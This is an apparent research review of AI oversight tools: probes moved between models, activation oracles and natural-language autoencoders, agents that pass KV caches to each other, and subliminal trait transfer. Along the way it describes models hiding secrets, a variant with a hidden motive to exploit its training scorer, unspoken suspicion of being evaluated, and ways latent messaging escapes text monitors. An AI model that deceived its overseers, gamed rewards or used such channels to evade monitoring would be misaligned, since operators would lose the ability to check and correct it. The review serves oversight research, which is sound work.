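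The loss of separation would matter to an operator who can tolerate few false alarms. Suppose the scores for positive and negative cases follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the receiving model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97. At a 1% false-alarm rate, that probe detects about 63% of positive cases. A moved probe with 72% of the separation has an AUROC of 0.91, which is 88% of the original probe's above-chance AUROC, but it detects only about 34% of positive cases at the same false-alarm rate.

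A harder test gave weaker results. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) used a probe from one model to detect hallucinated answers to trivia questions in another. Their map combined information from several layers, and they tested it on 42 ordered pairs of models from three families. The average AUROC was 0.66 when the monitored model was larger than the probe's source model, 0.68 when the two were similar in size and 0.69 when the monitored model was smaller. This was better than every other mapping method they tried, but too weak to rely on alone.

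One possible reason is that models hallucinate on different questions, whereas a review's sentiment doesn't depend on which model reads it. Sadeghi and Becker did get good transfer (89% to 96%) with a probe for questions that a model could not answer correctly. But in most of those cases the model had declined to answer, which may be easier to detect than a confident mistake.

### Stitching models from one family

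Models from one family should be easier to connect, since they usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) connected a smaller and a larger model in each of three families. They trained maps between the two models in both directions together, with a penalty to make each map undo the other.

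To test the maps, they ran the first layers of one model, converted the vectors, and used the later layers of the other model to finish the prediction. The table shows average loss per token in nats (lower is better).

| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
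| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues consider the stitched models' predictions close to the originals'. The stitched models still work as language models, but none beats the small model alone. In the Gemma pair, switching from the small model to the large one raises the loss by 0.92 nats compared with the large model alone, which makes the correct next token about 2.5 times less likely on average.

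Probes transferred well. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the activations of Pythia 70M was about as accurate on converted activations from Pythia 160M as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Steering vectors transferred less reliably. Vectors that made Gemma 2 answer in a particular language worked well for some languages and poorly for others when moved between the 2B and 9B versions. They tended to work better for more frequent languages, and vectors for formatting instructions transferred less well.

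This resembles the pattern between model families, but Chen and colleagues tested probes on Pythia and steering on Gemma, so their results do not show that steering vectors are inherently harder to transfer than probes.

### A close match that did not help

In principle, an overseer could receive another model's complete activations instead of reading one concept from them. Zhang and Xin (2026) tried a simple version of this in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*. They gave Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M the same questions, which required combining several facts. They then converted the smaller model's activations with a linear map and inserted them into a middle layer of the larger model.

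The map scored well on the usual measures. The converted vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the larger model's own vectors, where 1 means the same direction, and the map explained about 88% of the variance. The table shows how often the larger model's output contained the correct answer.

| Vectors in the larger model's middle layer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its own | 8.8% |
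| Its own plus a small amount of the converted vectors | 9.3% |
| A blend with 30% converted vectors | 4.9% |
| Converted vectors only | 0.3% |
| Converted vectors rescaled to the normal length | 0.8% |
| Converted vectors from a different question | 0.5% |
| Random vectors of the normal length | 0.0% |

The gain from adding a small amount of the converted vectors could easily be due to chance. Replacing the larger model's own vectors with the converted ones nearly eliminated correct answers. The converted vectors were much too short, averaging 0.85 in length compared with 68.7 for the larger model's own, because Zhang and Xin had trained the map on vectors scaled to length 1. But correcting the length hardly helped. The insertion program didn't cause the failure either, since removing the larger model's own vectors and putting them back left its score unchanged.

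The experiment was a poor test of whether one model can help another, because the larger model had already read the question and the smaller model may have had nothing useful to add. Giving the larger model text written by the smaller one instead of the original context did not help either, with 8.3% correct. The replacement test is still informative, because a perfect conversion would have reproduced the larger model's own vectors and kept the score at 8.8%.

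Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.97 can still differ in important ways. The angle between them is about 14 degrees, so even if they have the same length, the difference between them is nearly a quarter of that length. The similarity can also come from a part that all the vectors share. Suppose each vector consists of a shared part of length 10 and, at right angles to it, a part of length 2 that depends on the question. A map that always returned the shared part would have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but its output would contain no information about the question. Zhang and Xin's map probably did better than that, since it explained most of the variance, but the unexplained 12% could contain what the model needs to answer.

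Fitting a map by least squares penalizes errors of the same size equally, whatever their direction, even though some directions strongly affect the receiving network's later layers and others hardly affect them. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, much of Gemma's mean difference consisted of a component that was useful for neither reading nor steering. A map could score well by reproducing such a component accurately and still miss a smaller one that determines the answer.

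This also suggests why probes are easier to transfer than complete activations. A probe computes one number from the activation vector, so errors in most directions cancel out or have no effect. A steering vector has to push the model in a useful direction, but the rest of the model's state still comes from the model itself. Replacing the activations works only if the replacements are accurate enough in every direction that the later layers use.

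Chen and colleagues also replaced complete activations, with a smaller but still considerable loss. They trained their maps on vectors of normal length and measured average predictions on ordinary text, where a model can often guess the next token from grammar. Passing mapped activations from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M, which then completed the computation, added 0.85 nats per token. That would make a five-token answer about 70 times less likely if the increase were the same for every token. This problem also affects agents that exchange whole caches. Zhang and Xin suggest training a map on how well the receiving model uses the result.

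A converted probe is therefore best treated as a temporary measure for a new model. Sadeghi and Becker's concepts are fairly broad, and none requires a distinction as fine as the one between testing a network's defences and attacking it. The developer needs labelled examples to check the converted probe and set its threshold. With enough examples, training a new probe is safer and takes little more computation than running them through the new model.

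## Models trained to describe another model's activations

Probes are of little use to an auditor who doesn't know which concept to look for. Several research groups have therefore trained language models to take another model's activations as input and describe them in words. An auditor can ask these models open questions, for example about goals that never appear in the overseen model's output. But the answers come from a language model, which can make things up.

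### Asking questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, gave this name to models that answer arbitrary questions about activations. The auditor runs the overseen model on a text and saves its vectors from one layer, say three vectors from layer 18. The oracle's prompt then consists of "Layer 18:", three question marks as placeholders, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, a program adds one saved vector at each placeholder:

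h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder, v is the saved vector, and the bars stand for length. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the program divides v by 20 before adding it, so a vector from any layer is scaled to the length of h. The oracle's remaining layers process the sum, and the oracle writes an answer without receiving the original text.

The vectors v and h can be added only if they have the same length. Llama 3.1 8B's vectors have 4,096 numbers and Qwen3 4B's have 2,560, so neither model's vectors can be added to the other's. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the overseen model to be the oracle, so the vectors have the right length and their numbers keep their meaning. The copy still needs training because it has never received a middle-layer vector at such an early layer.

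Each oracle trained on about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the passage the activation vectors came from, a task that requires no labels. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, and 64,000 were questions about the instructions a model had received before a conversation. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3 8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

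In the main tests, oracles had to report information that the text did not contain. In one, versions of Gemma 2 9B had learned to give clues to a secret word without ever writing it. An oracle trained only on the original Gemma named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. In another, Llama 3.3 70B followed a coded instruction that it would not reveal. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. A text-only method, having the model complete a sentence such as "The secret is", beat the oracle on one of three such tests.

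The oracle can also take as input the difference between two models' vectors for the same harmless prompt. Karvonen and colleagues used this on models fine-tuned to give bad advice. An auditing agent that received the oracle's descriptions scored about 2 out of 5, as it did with an earlier method that needed tuning for each task. A score of 2 means that the agent identified the topic, such as finance, but not that the advice was bad.

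In another test, models learned facts about 100 invented people, and the oracle had to name a person's favourite food or sport from activations for the person's name. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The open models themselves answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly. An oracle's failure to report a fact is therefore weak evidence that the overseen model lacks it. Wrong answers are also hard to spot, because the oracle's training did not teach it to express uncertainty.

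### Describing a vector and rebuilding it

Most of an oracle's question-and-answer training depends on questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for such questions by testing whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation vector.

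Their method uses two copies of the overseen model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ, and the measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

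E is the average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tuned both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 by rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that the reconstructor could use.

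Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning rather than in a private code the two copies could have invented.

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. The failed transfer between Pythia models showed that a rebuilt vector can score even higher and still lack what the network needs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation, changing the planned rhyme it described from "rabbit" to "mouse". Replacing the activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited description did not change the model's rhyme. Adding the difference between the vectors rebuilt from the edited and original descriptions worked about half the time.

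The descriptions also make many false statements about the input. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Broad themes were right more often than names and quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstruction score (FVE) improved. Deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

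An auditor can compare such statements with the text, but statements about what the model is thinking are harder to check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, avoids calling a description about dogs "false" even when the input is a baking recipe, because the network might conceivably be computing something about dogs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested indirectly whether the descriptions reveal when Opus 4.6 suspects it is being evaluated. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens per response and flagged the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. The method flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those Opus 4.6 never expressed the suspicion in its text. It also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or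 left it unchanged. The percentages are useful only for comparison, because reading more tokens would raise them.

One audit examined a Claude Haiku 3.5 variant whose hidden motive was to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores models during training. The variant had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fabricated Oxford study. Auditing agents with the autoencoder could identify the motive without searching the training data. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the variant, so its weights also held information about the study. Its descriptions, which sometimes named Oxford, may have drawn on that information as well as on the activations.

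The method is too slow to run on every token of a long session. Training also takes a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips.

### One reader for several model families

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a reader that does not have to be a copy of the overseen model. A small network called an adapter converts an activation from the overseen model into 64 vectors, each the same size as the reader's token embeddings. With Llama 3.1 8B as the overseen model and Qwen3 4B as the reader, the adapter has about 241 million parameters. Unlike the linear maps used for probes, the adapter is not meant to reproduce the corresponding activation in the reader.

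In the first stage of training, the reader's weights stay fixed while the adapter learns to produce vectors from which the reader can reconstruct the input text. In the second, the adapter and a small set of weights added to the reader are trained together on about 950,000 questions and answers. Because the training targets are text, the two models don't need to share a tokenizer. To oversee another model, a developer can keep the tuned reader and train only a new adapter.

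The test had 1,500 questions about short texts, covering facts, summaries, and properties such as topic or sentiment. The table gives BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to the reference answer (higher is better). Activation oracles extend an earlier method, LatentQA. Both methods use a copy of a model to read that model's activations.

| Method | Qwen3 4B, all questions | Qwen3 4B, facts | Llama 3.1 8B, all questions | Llama 3.1 8B, facts |
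|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal verbalizer, same model as reader | 0.344 | 0.374 | 0.379 | 0.421 |
| Universal verbalizer, Qwen3 4B as reader | (same as above) | (same as above) | 0.369 | 0.402 |
| Qwen3 4B reader tuned on the other model, new adapter only | 0.347 | 0.372 | 0.346 | 0.381 |
| LatentQA | 0.327 | 0.349 | 0.370 | 0.408 |
| Activation oracle | 0.234 | 0.158 | 0.362 | 0.397 |

Qwen reads Llama's activations almost as well as Llama does, and a larger reader can do better than Llama. With Qwen3 14B as the reader, the score for Llama's activations rose to 0.388. Training a separate reader can also take less compute. A 4-billion-parameter reader for a 12-billion-parameter model took 14.3 GPU-hours per pass through the data, compared with 33.6 for a copy of the larger model, though the smaller reader's predictions were slightly worse.

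None of these readers is accurate, however. Two language models compared samples of the universal verbalizer's answers with the source texts. On factual questions, they rated 64% to 70% of answers as at least partly right about the topic, but only 24% to 30% as at least partly right about the details. For summaries, the figures were 8% to 16% for the topic and 4% to 6% for the details.

A fluent answer could also come from the reader's own knowledge, so the researchers removed parts of the system to test this. The original reader did poorly without activations, and vectors from an untrained adapter did not help. The tuned reader did much better without activations on questions about properties such as sentiment, apparently because it had learned what answers to expect. It remained much weaker on facts and summaries, where only the full system did well. So the correct factual details come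 largely from the activations, but a good score on questions about properties is poor evidence that the reader is using them.

The test is also easier than a real audit in that every answer was in a text of at most 64 tokens, which an overseer could have read. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on secrets absent from the text, but the universal verbalizer has no comparable result.

### Oracles that learn to omit a concept

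In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that oracles trained on the exact model under audit read it worse than an oracle trained on the original model. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 8B to hide one of five words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book"), trained an oracle on the activations of each version, and compared these oracles with one trained on the original Qwen3 8B. The table covers versions that gave clues to their word and were fine-tuned only on this word-hiding game.

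| Oracle's training activations | Named the hidden word | Named it or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

When the hiding models had learned to refuse instead of giving clues, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

The oracle's blind spot depends on its training. When a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon" gave clues, the oracle trained on the "leaf" model mainly suppressed "leaf", and the one trained on the "moon" model mainly suppressed "moon". The original oracle assigned "leaf" an average probability of 0.060 and "moon" 0.320. The "leaf" oracle assigned them 0.011 and 0.239, and the "moon" oracle 0.069 and 0.143.

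A likely explanation is that nearly all the activations an oracle trained on contained a trace of the word, while the training questions were unrelated to it. The oracle could then lower its training error by ignoring the trace. Every oracle started from the original Qwen3 8B, not from the overseen model's weights, so it did not inherit that model's tendency to keep the word secret.

Bersia and Gaintseva also looked for the missing word inside the oracles. When the overseen model gave clues, probes on a late layer of the oracles identified which of the five words it was hiding about 93% of the time, even in oracles with the blind spot. The probes were trained and tested on examples from the same fine-tuned models, so they may partly have recognized the model instead of the word. In a more direct test, Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 only. This raised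 the hidden word's probability by a factor of 1.5 to 3, so the information must have reached the oracle, and its fine-tuning was keeping the word out of the answer.

The oracle's confidence does not reveal its blind spot. On clues from the "leaf" model, the oracle with the blind spot gave its top answer an average probability of 0.86 and "leaf" only 0.28. The original oracle gave its top answer 0.80 and "leaf" 0.63.

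### A copy or a separate reader

A copy of the overseen model can read its activations without any conversion between networks. It also has the overseen model's knowledge, which may have helped in the Haiku audit, but it may share that model's faults too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with a hidden trigger cannot put that trigger into words, in which case a copy might also fail to describe it. They did not test this. A later section covers how often related models make the same mistakes.

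A separate reader model might avoid these inherited limits, but it needs a new adapter for each overseen model and layer. If the reader gives a wrong answer, the auditor can't easily tell whether the adapter lost the information or the reader misinterpreted it. Testing the adapter on known texts can show that it conveys what a text is about, but the adapter could still fail to convey a concealed goal.

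A separate reader might not escape the blind spots that Bersia and Gaintseva found, because those came from the training activations, and an adapter trained on the same activations could learn to discard the same concept. Training the reader on an earlier version of the model, as Karvonen and colleagues did, helps with anything that later fine-tuning adds, but not with a trait that the earlier version already had. To test for that case, a developer would have to plant a known secret in a copy of the model before training the reader.

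## Agents that exchange internal states instead of text

Some developers split a task among several AI agents, such as a planner, a critic and a solver. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions, and they normally send each other written messages. Researchers have begun to replace these messages with the sender's KV cache. This is faster and might preserve information that writing would lose, but it leaves an overseer with no text to read.

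### Handing over a cache

A model can continue from a KV cache without the text that produced it. When a planner model sends its plan to a solver model as text, the planner writes the plan token by token, and the solver processes it from the first layer up. When the planner's cache is sent instead, a program places the planner's keys and values in front of the solver's own in each layer, and the solver continues as if it had processed the planner's tokens itself.

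*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the handover loses no information if both agents run the same network. The same network computes the same keys and values from the same input, so the solver ends up with the same ones whether it computes them again or receives a copy.

When the planner and solver are different networks, the solver's queries no longer fit the planner's keys. Suppose the planner's network marks a date with the key (4, 0) and looks for dates with the query (3, 0). Their product is 12, so a copy of the planner attends strongly to the date. If the solver is a separately trained network of the same shape, it might look for dates with the query (0, 3). The product is then 0, and the solver overlooks the date without any error message. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also points out that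 a shared architecture does not make two models' vectors compatible. In practice, a direct handover requires copies of one model.

### LatentMAS

Zou and colleagues' system, LatentMAS, also changes how the agents reason. A model normally picks a token and takes it as its next input. In LatentMAS, the program skips the token and feeds the top layer's vector h back in, after converting it to the form of an input vector:

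e = h W_a, with W_a ≈ W_out⁺ W_in

W_in holds each vocabulary token's input vector, and W_out holds the vector that the network uses to score each token. The symbol ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix is not square. Each agent runs up to 80 such steps and passes on its cache. In one version, the agents are a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, and only the solver writes text.

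Zou and colleagues argue that writing is slow and discards information. They estimate that one vector in Qwen3 4B can hold as much information as 236 tokens of text. The estimate assumes that the vector encodes 2,560 independent features, each positive, negative or absent, which gives 3^2560 possible states. With a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, distinguishing that many states takes 2,560 × ln 3 / ln 152,000 ≈ 236 tokens. The agents may use little of this capacity. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, a study of a similar four-agent system, found that most of the available space was effectively unused.

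The table shows accuracy and running time for Qwen3 14B.

| Benchmark | One agent | Four agents, text | Four agents, caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7%, 536 s | 93.8%, 3,729 s | 95.2%, 1,952 s |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 64.7%, 1,360 s | 80.3%, 4,142 s | 80.7%, 1,420 s |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 76.8%, 1,084 s | 81.1%, 4,062 s | 86.5%, 1,285 s |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 63.3%, 1,018 s | 63.3%, 4,554 s | 66.7%, 1,149 s |

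Across all models and benchmarks, LatentMAS was about four times as fast as the text version, mainly because its agents take at most 80 steps, while the text agents write thousands of tokens. Its gain in accuracy averaged only 2.8% over the text version, compared with 14.6% over a single agent. On AIME, which has 30 problems, the gain over text was one problem.

The caches' contribution is also unclear. When Zou and colleagues had the latent agents of Qwen3 8B communicate in text, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.8% to 85.5%. But the agents passed on only the last 128 tokens, and the ordinary text system scored 92.3%. *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* reports that removing the transfer between agents did not hurt performance in mathematics and science. In programming, agents that exchanged latent messages outperformed a single agent, but agents that exchanged text did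 much better than both.

### Cache-to-Cache

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, connect different models by training a small network to translate between their caches. They object that text is ambiguous, as well as slower and less informative. In their example, a writing model inserts text in the wrong place because it misinterprets a coding model's instruction about a paragraph marker.

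Both models first process the same question. If C_n is the receiver's cache in layer n and S_m the sender's cache in the matching layer, the new cache is

C_n + F_n(C_n, S_m)

where F_n is the trained network, including a switch that can turn the addition off for that layer. The program pairs the layers from the top down. To handle different tokenizers, it turns each of the receiver's tokens into text and encodes that with the sender's tokenizer. If this gives several tokens, it uses the one that covers the most text.

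In one test, Qwen2.5 0.5B helped Qwen3 0.6B answer multiple-choice questions. Generating a written hint took 1,312 milliseconds, while combining the caches took 90 milliseconds. The table shows accuracy averaged over four benchmarks, calculated from the paper's results.

| Set-up | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver with written hints | 42.6% |
| Receiver fine-tuned, no sender | 41.5% |
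| Cache-to-Cache, sender is a copy of the receiver | 46.4% |
| Cache-to-Cache, sender is Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.0% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the trained network between the models, although Fu and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that the second model contributes something of its own. A copy of the receiver, which knows nothing the receiver doesn't, already provides 9.5 of the 11 points gained. The comparison with text isn't quite fair either, because no such training went into the written hints.

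The receiver also still needs its own cache. Replacing that cache with the translated one, instead of adding the two together, lowered the average to 20.7%. Similarly, converted activations failed to replace a Pythia model's own.

### When the receiver lacks the question

A message matters more when it tells the receiver something new. Chen and colleagues (June 2026, revised in October) studied this case. They first had Qwen3 4B pass its cache to a copy of itself, with parts of the cache blanked out. When the copy also had the question, it scored 88.3% on GSM8K with only 10 of the cache's 288 parts, compared with 91.7% with the full cache. Without the question, its accuracy was still low with 150 parts.

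They then trained adapters between different models in two stages. In the first, the adapter learns to produce the cache that the receiver would have computed from the same text, by minimizing

L = Σ ( ‖K̃ − K‖² + ‖Ṽ − V‖² )

where K and V are the receiver's own keys and values, K̃ and Ṽ are the converted ones, and the sum runs over all parts of the cache. If the tokenizers differ, the program compares positions where both have a token boundary. In the second stage, the adapter learns from how well the receiver answers with the converted cache.

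Chen and colleagues tested all six ordered pairs of Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B on six benchmarks. When the receiver did not have the question, the adapter beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of the 36 combinations of pair and benchmark. Its GSM8K scores ranged from 81.6% to 91.4%, compared with 18.6% to 56.8% for text.

These text scores are a weak baseline, because a sender could have copied the question into its message. In a better comparison, where the text system had the question, it scored 89.4% on GSM8K and 63.2% on MATH-500 with Qwen3 8B as the sender and 4B as the receiver. The adapter scored 91.4% and 81.6% without the question, using about a fifth of the computation, but it had trained on these kinds of problems. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Redux, which the adapter had not trained for, the text system did better in all six pairs when both models had the question.

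The only test across families used Mistral 7B as the sender and Qwen3 4B as the receiver. The adapter beat text on all six benchmarks with the question, but without it the adapter won only on the three that its training covered and lost on the other three. Every new pair of models needs its own adapter, so an agent cannot pass its cache to a model it has not been paired with.

### Swapping in another problem's cache

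A higher score does not prove that the receiver used the message. In August 2026, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by giving the receiver the cache from a different problem. Such a cache is as well formed as the right one, so any drop in accuracy has to come from its content. If C_i is the cache for problem i and C_j the cache for another problem, the effect of the content is

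τ = accuracy with C_i − accuracy with C_j

The first test used questions that the receiver could not answer alone. The sender received four invented facts, each pairing a name with a word, such as "invyqqz" with "zevrlel". The receiver then had to choose which of four names went with a given word. The table shows the percentage of correct answers over 1,500 attempts, with Qwen3 8B as the receiver. KVComm is a system that passed on only 11 of the sender's 36 layers.

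| Cache given to the receiver | LatentMAS | KVComm | Cache-to-Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the right problem | 100.0 | 31.6 | 23.0 |
| From another problem | 11.1 | 22.6 | 22.7 |
| From facts irrelevant to the question | 24.3 | 23.8 | 21.3 |
| All zeros | 1.8 | 24.3 | 6.0 |

LatentMAS transferred the facts perfectly. When given another problem's cache, it did worse than guessing, because about 64% of its answers followed that problem's facts. It also transferred facts with four other models, although Mistral-Nemo 12B reached only about 85%. KVComm transferred a little, and Cache-to-Cache showed no detectable transfer, though zeroing its cache disrupted the receiver.

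The results for LatentMAS were very different on GSM8K, MedQA and the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, where the receiver had the question. In seven tests with Qwen3 models, using the right cache instead of another problem's changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.5 points. Cheng and colleagues could rule out an effect as large as 2.8 points, a figure based on LatentMAS's reported gain over text. With Mistral-Nemo, they found no benefit but could not rule one out. On MedQA, replacing the right cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while replacing it with another problem's cache lowered it by only 0.4. Accuracy there apparently depended on the receiver having a normal cache, but hardly on whether that cache came from the same problem.

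The result for Cache-to-Cache is narrower, because its designers trained it for models that both have the question and the audit covered only one released version. Cheng and colleagues do not claim that its benchmark gains are false, but a copy of the receiver produced most of those gains, so there is little evidence that the sender's particular message matters much.

The audit did not include Chen and colleagues' adapter. Their results are still strong evidence of transfer, because the model solved 80% to 90% of mathematics problems without being shown the questions, which it could hardly have done if it had received no information about them.

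### What the overseer can still read

A text-based safety classifier can check the question given to LatentMAS and the solver's final answer, but nothing in between. The other three agents produce vectors that do not correspond to tokens, so saving token ids would not help. An operator could save the inputs and recompute the caches later, but would still have to interpret the caches. On problems the solver can handle alone, the operator would lose a readable record in exchange for messages whose content adds little or nothing to accuracy.

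Cache-to-Cache hides less from the overseer because its sender only processes a text that the operator can also read. The overseer can't see how the sender interpreted the text, but there is no hidden chain of intermediate plans.

An overseer with access to the caches could try to decode them. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* found that linear classifiers could identify the task and the agent's role from its hidden states almost perfectly. But identifying an agent as a planner working on a mathematics problem reveals little about its plan. Models that describe activations in words might reveal more, but they often get details wrong and were trained on activations from ordinary text.

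### Requiring a text record

LatentMAS has a debug mode in which each agent passes its cache to the next agent and also writes text from the same context. Zou and colleagues checked this text on 100 GSM8K problems. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and wrong in 18 of the 20 where the final answer was wrong. They consider this evidence that the text faithfully reflects the latent reasoning.

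The test can't establish that, because a hard problem can cause the same model to make the same mistake twice. In one of their examples, a single sentence of the question gives a doll the same price as three action figures and a red car a price of $4. The refiner's text adds the car's price to the doll's, and the solver does the same, arriving at $54 instead of $50. The solver may have taken the error from the refiner's cache or misread the sentence independently. A better test would change the cache and check whether the text changes with it. Writing the extra text also takes time, which removes much of the reason for using caches.

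*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) describes a system in which each specialist agent sends a short written statement along with its cache. A verifier reads the statements, while a coordinator uses the caches to produce the answer. A statement can disagree with its cache, so a plausible statement does not show that the cache is sound. On 65 problems with evidence split among the agents, exact-answer accuracy was 33.8% with caches and 23.1% with text, a difference of seven problems.

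### Seals, watermarks and filters

Other proposals protect a cache in transit between agents. Brito and Baquero attach a cryptographic seal that covers the cache, the written statement, and the identities of the agent and model. If any of these changes after the agent seals them, the check fails. In their tests, the check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. The seal offers no protection if the agent produces a harmful cache and seals it.

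*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) instead adds a faint pattern to the cache's keys and values, which the operator can check with a secret key. The check detected the mark in all 1,500 handovers, with no false positives, and identified which layers had been altered. Accuracy on GSM8K was 92.4% with the mark and 92.0% without. The method assumes that all agents have the same architecture and that the operator's master secret stays secret. Like the seal, the mark verifies where a cache came from, not whether its content is safe. Each agent has a key for its own mark, so a misbehaving agent can mark its own harmful cache, and checks further down the chain cover this case only partly.

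A cache can also carry private information that an agent would leave out of a written message. *LCGuard* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter that changes the cache before the agent sends it. A second network tries to reconstruct the private input from the filtered cache, and the filter learns to prevent this while keeping the cache useful for the task. On a privacy benchmark with four copies of Qwen3 4B, the leakage score fell from 0.58 to 0.20. The task score fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, but the helpfulness score fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

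The filter does not check whether a message is true or harmful. Its protection also depends on the network it was trained against, and a better network might recover more. Such a filter could also hinder oversight, because a cache that is harder for an outsider to decode may be harder for a monitor to read.

### Written messages can mislead too

Written messages are sometimes a poor guide to what agents compute, and losing them matters less when they are. An agent can leave out its real reasons or give different ones. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations sometimes included a suspicion of being evaluated that never appeared in its text. A cache contains more of what the sender computed than a summary does, so an overseer that could read caches reliably might learn more from them than from text.

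But if agents can communicate only in text, the overseer has everything the receiver got from the sender, even when the sender is dishonest. A planner may conceal why it wants a file deleted, but it still has to write the instruction to delete it. The overseer could still miss a hidden meaning in the words, a problem the next section discusses for training data. When agents exchange caches instead, the overseer has neither a reliable account of the sender's reasons nor a readable copy of the message.

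### Use outside research

As of late 2026, cache messages appear to be largely confined to research. Asif and colleagues wrote in May that most multi-agent systems still communicate in natural language. Fu and colleagues note that Anthropic's MCP, which connects agents with tools, and Google's A2A, which connects agents with each other, also use text. Even the October research system in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses four copies of one model, and its last agent still writes the answer in text.

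*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 methods for exchanging internal states, recommends text when people need to check the messages or when agents belong to different organizations. The methods need access to both models' internals, which rules out most closed models unless the provider runs the whole system. Caches are also large, averaging about 279 megabytes per problem in Brito and Baquero's tests.

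These obstacles are smaller inside one company. A provider has full access to its own models and can run many copies of the same one. Brito and Baquero point out that serving systems already store caches and move them between machines to save computation. A provider could therefore adopt latent messages without customers noticing, since the final answer would still arrive as text.

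## Traits passed from model to model in data that looks harmless

An overseer can miss part of what passes between two models even when they exchange only text and the overseer reads all of it. In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that one model can pass a preference to another through lists of numbers that contain no reference to it, which they called subliminal learning. This matters for oversight because developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and may rely on another model to check it first.

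### The owl experiment

The researchers gave a teacher model a trait, for example through a hidden instruction to love owls. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and a filter discarded any answer that broke the number format. The researchers fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the teacher's base model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more often than it had before fine-tuning. The effect also occurs with code and written-out reasoning, and with more worrying traits such as misaligned behaviour.

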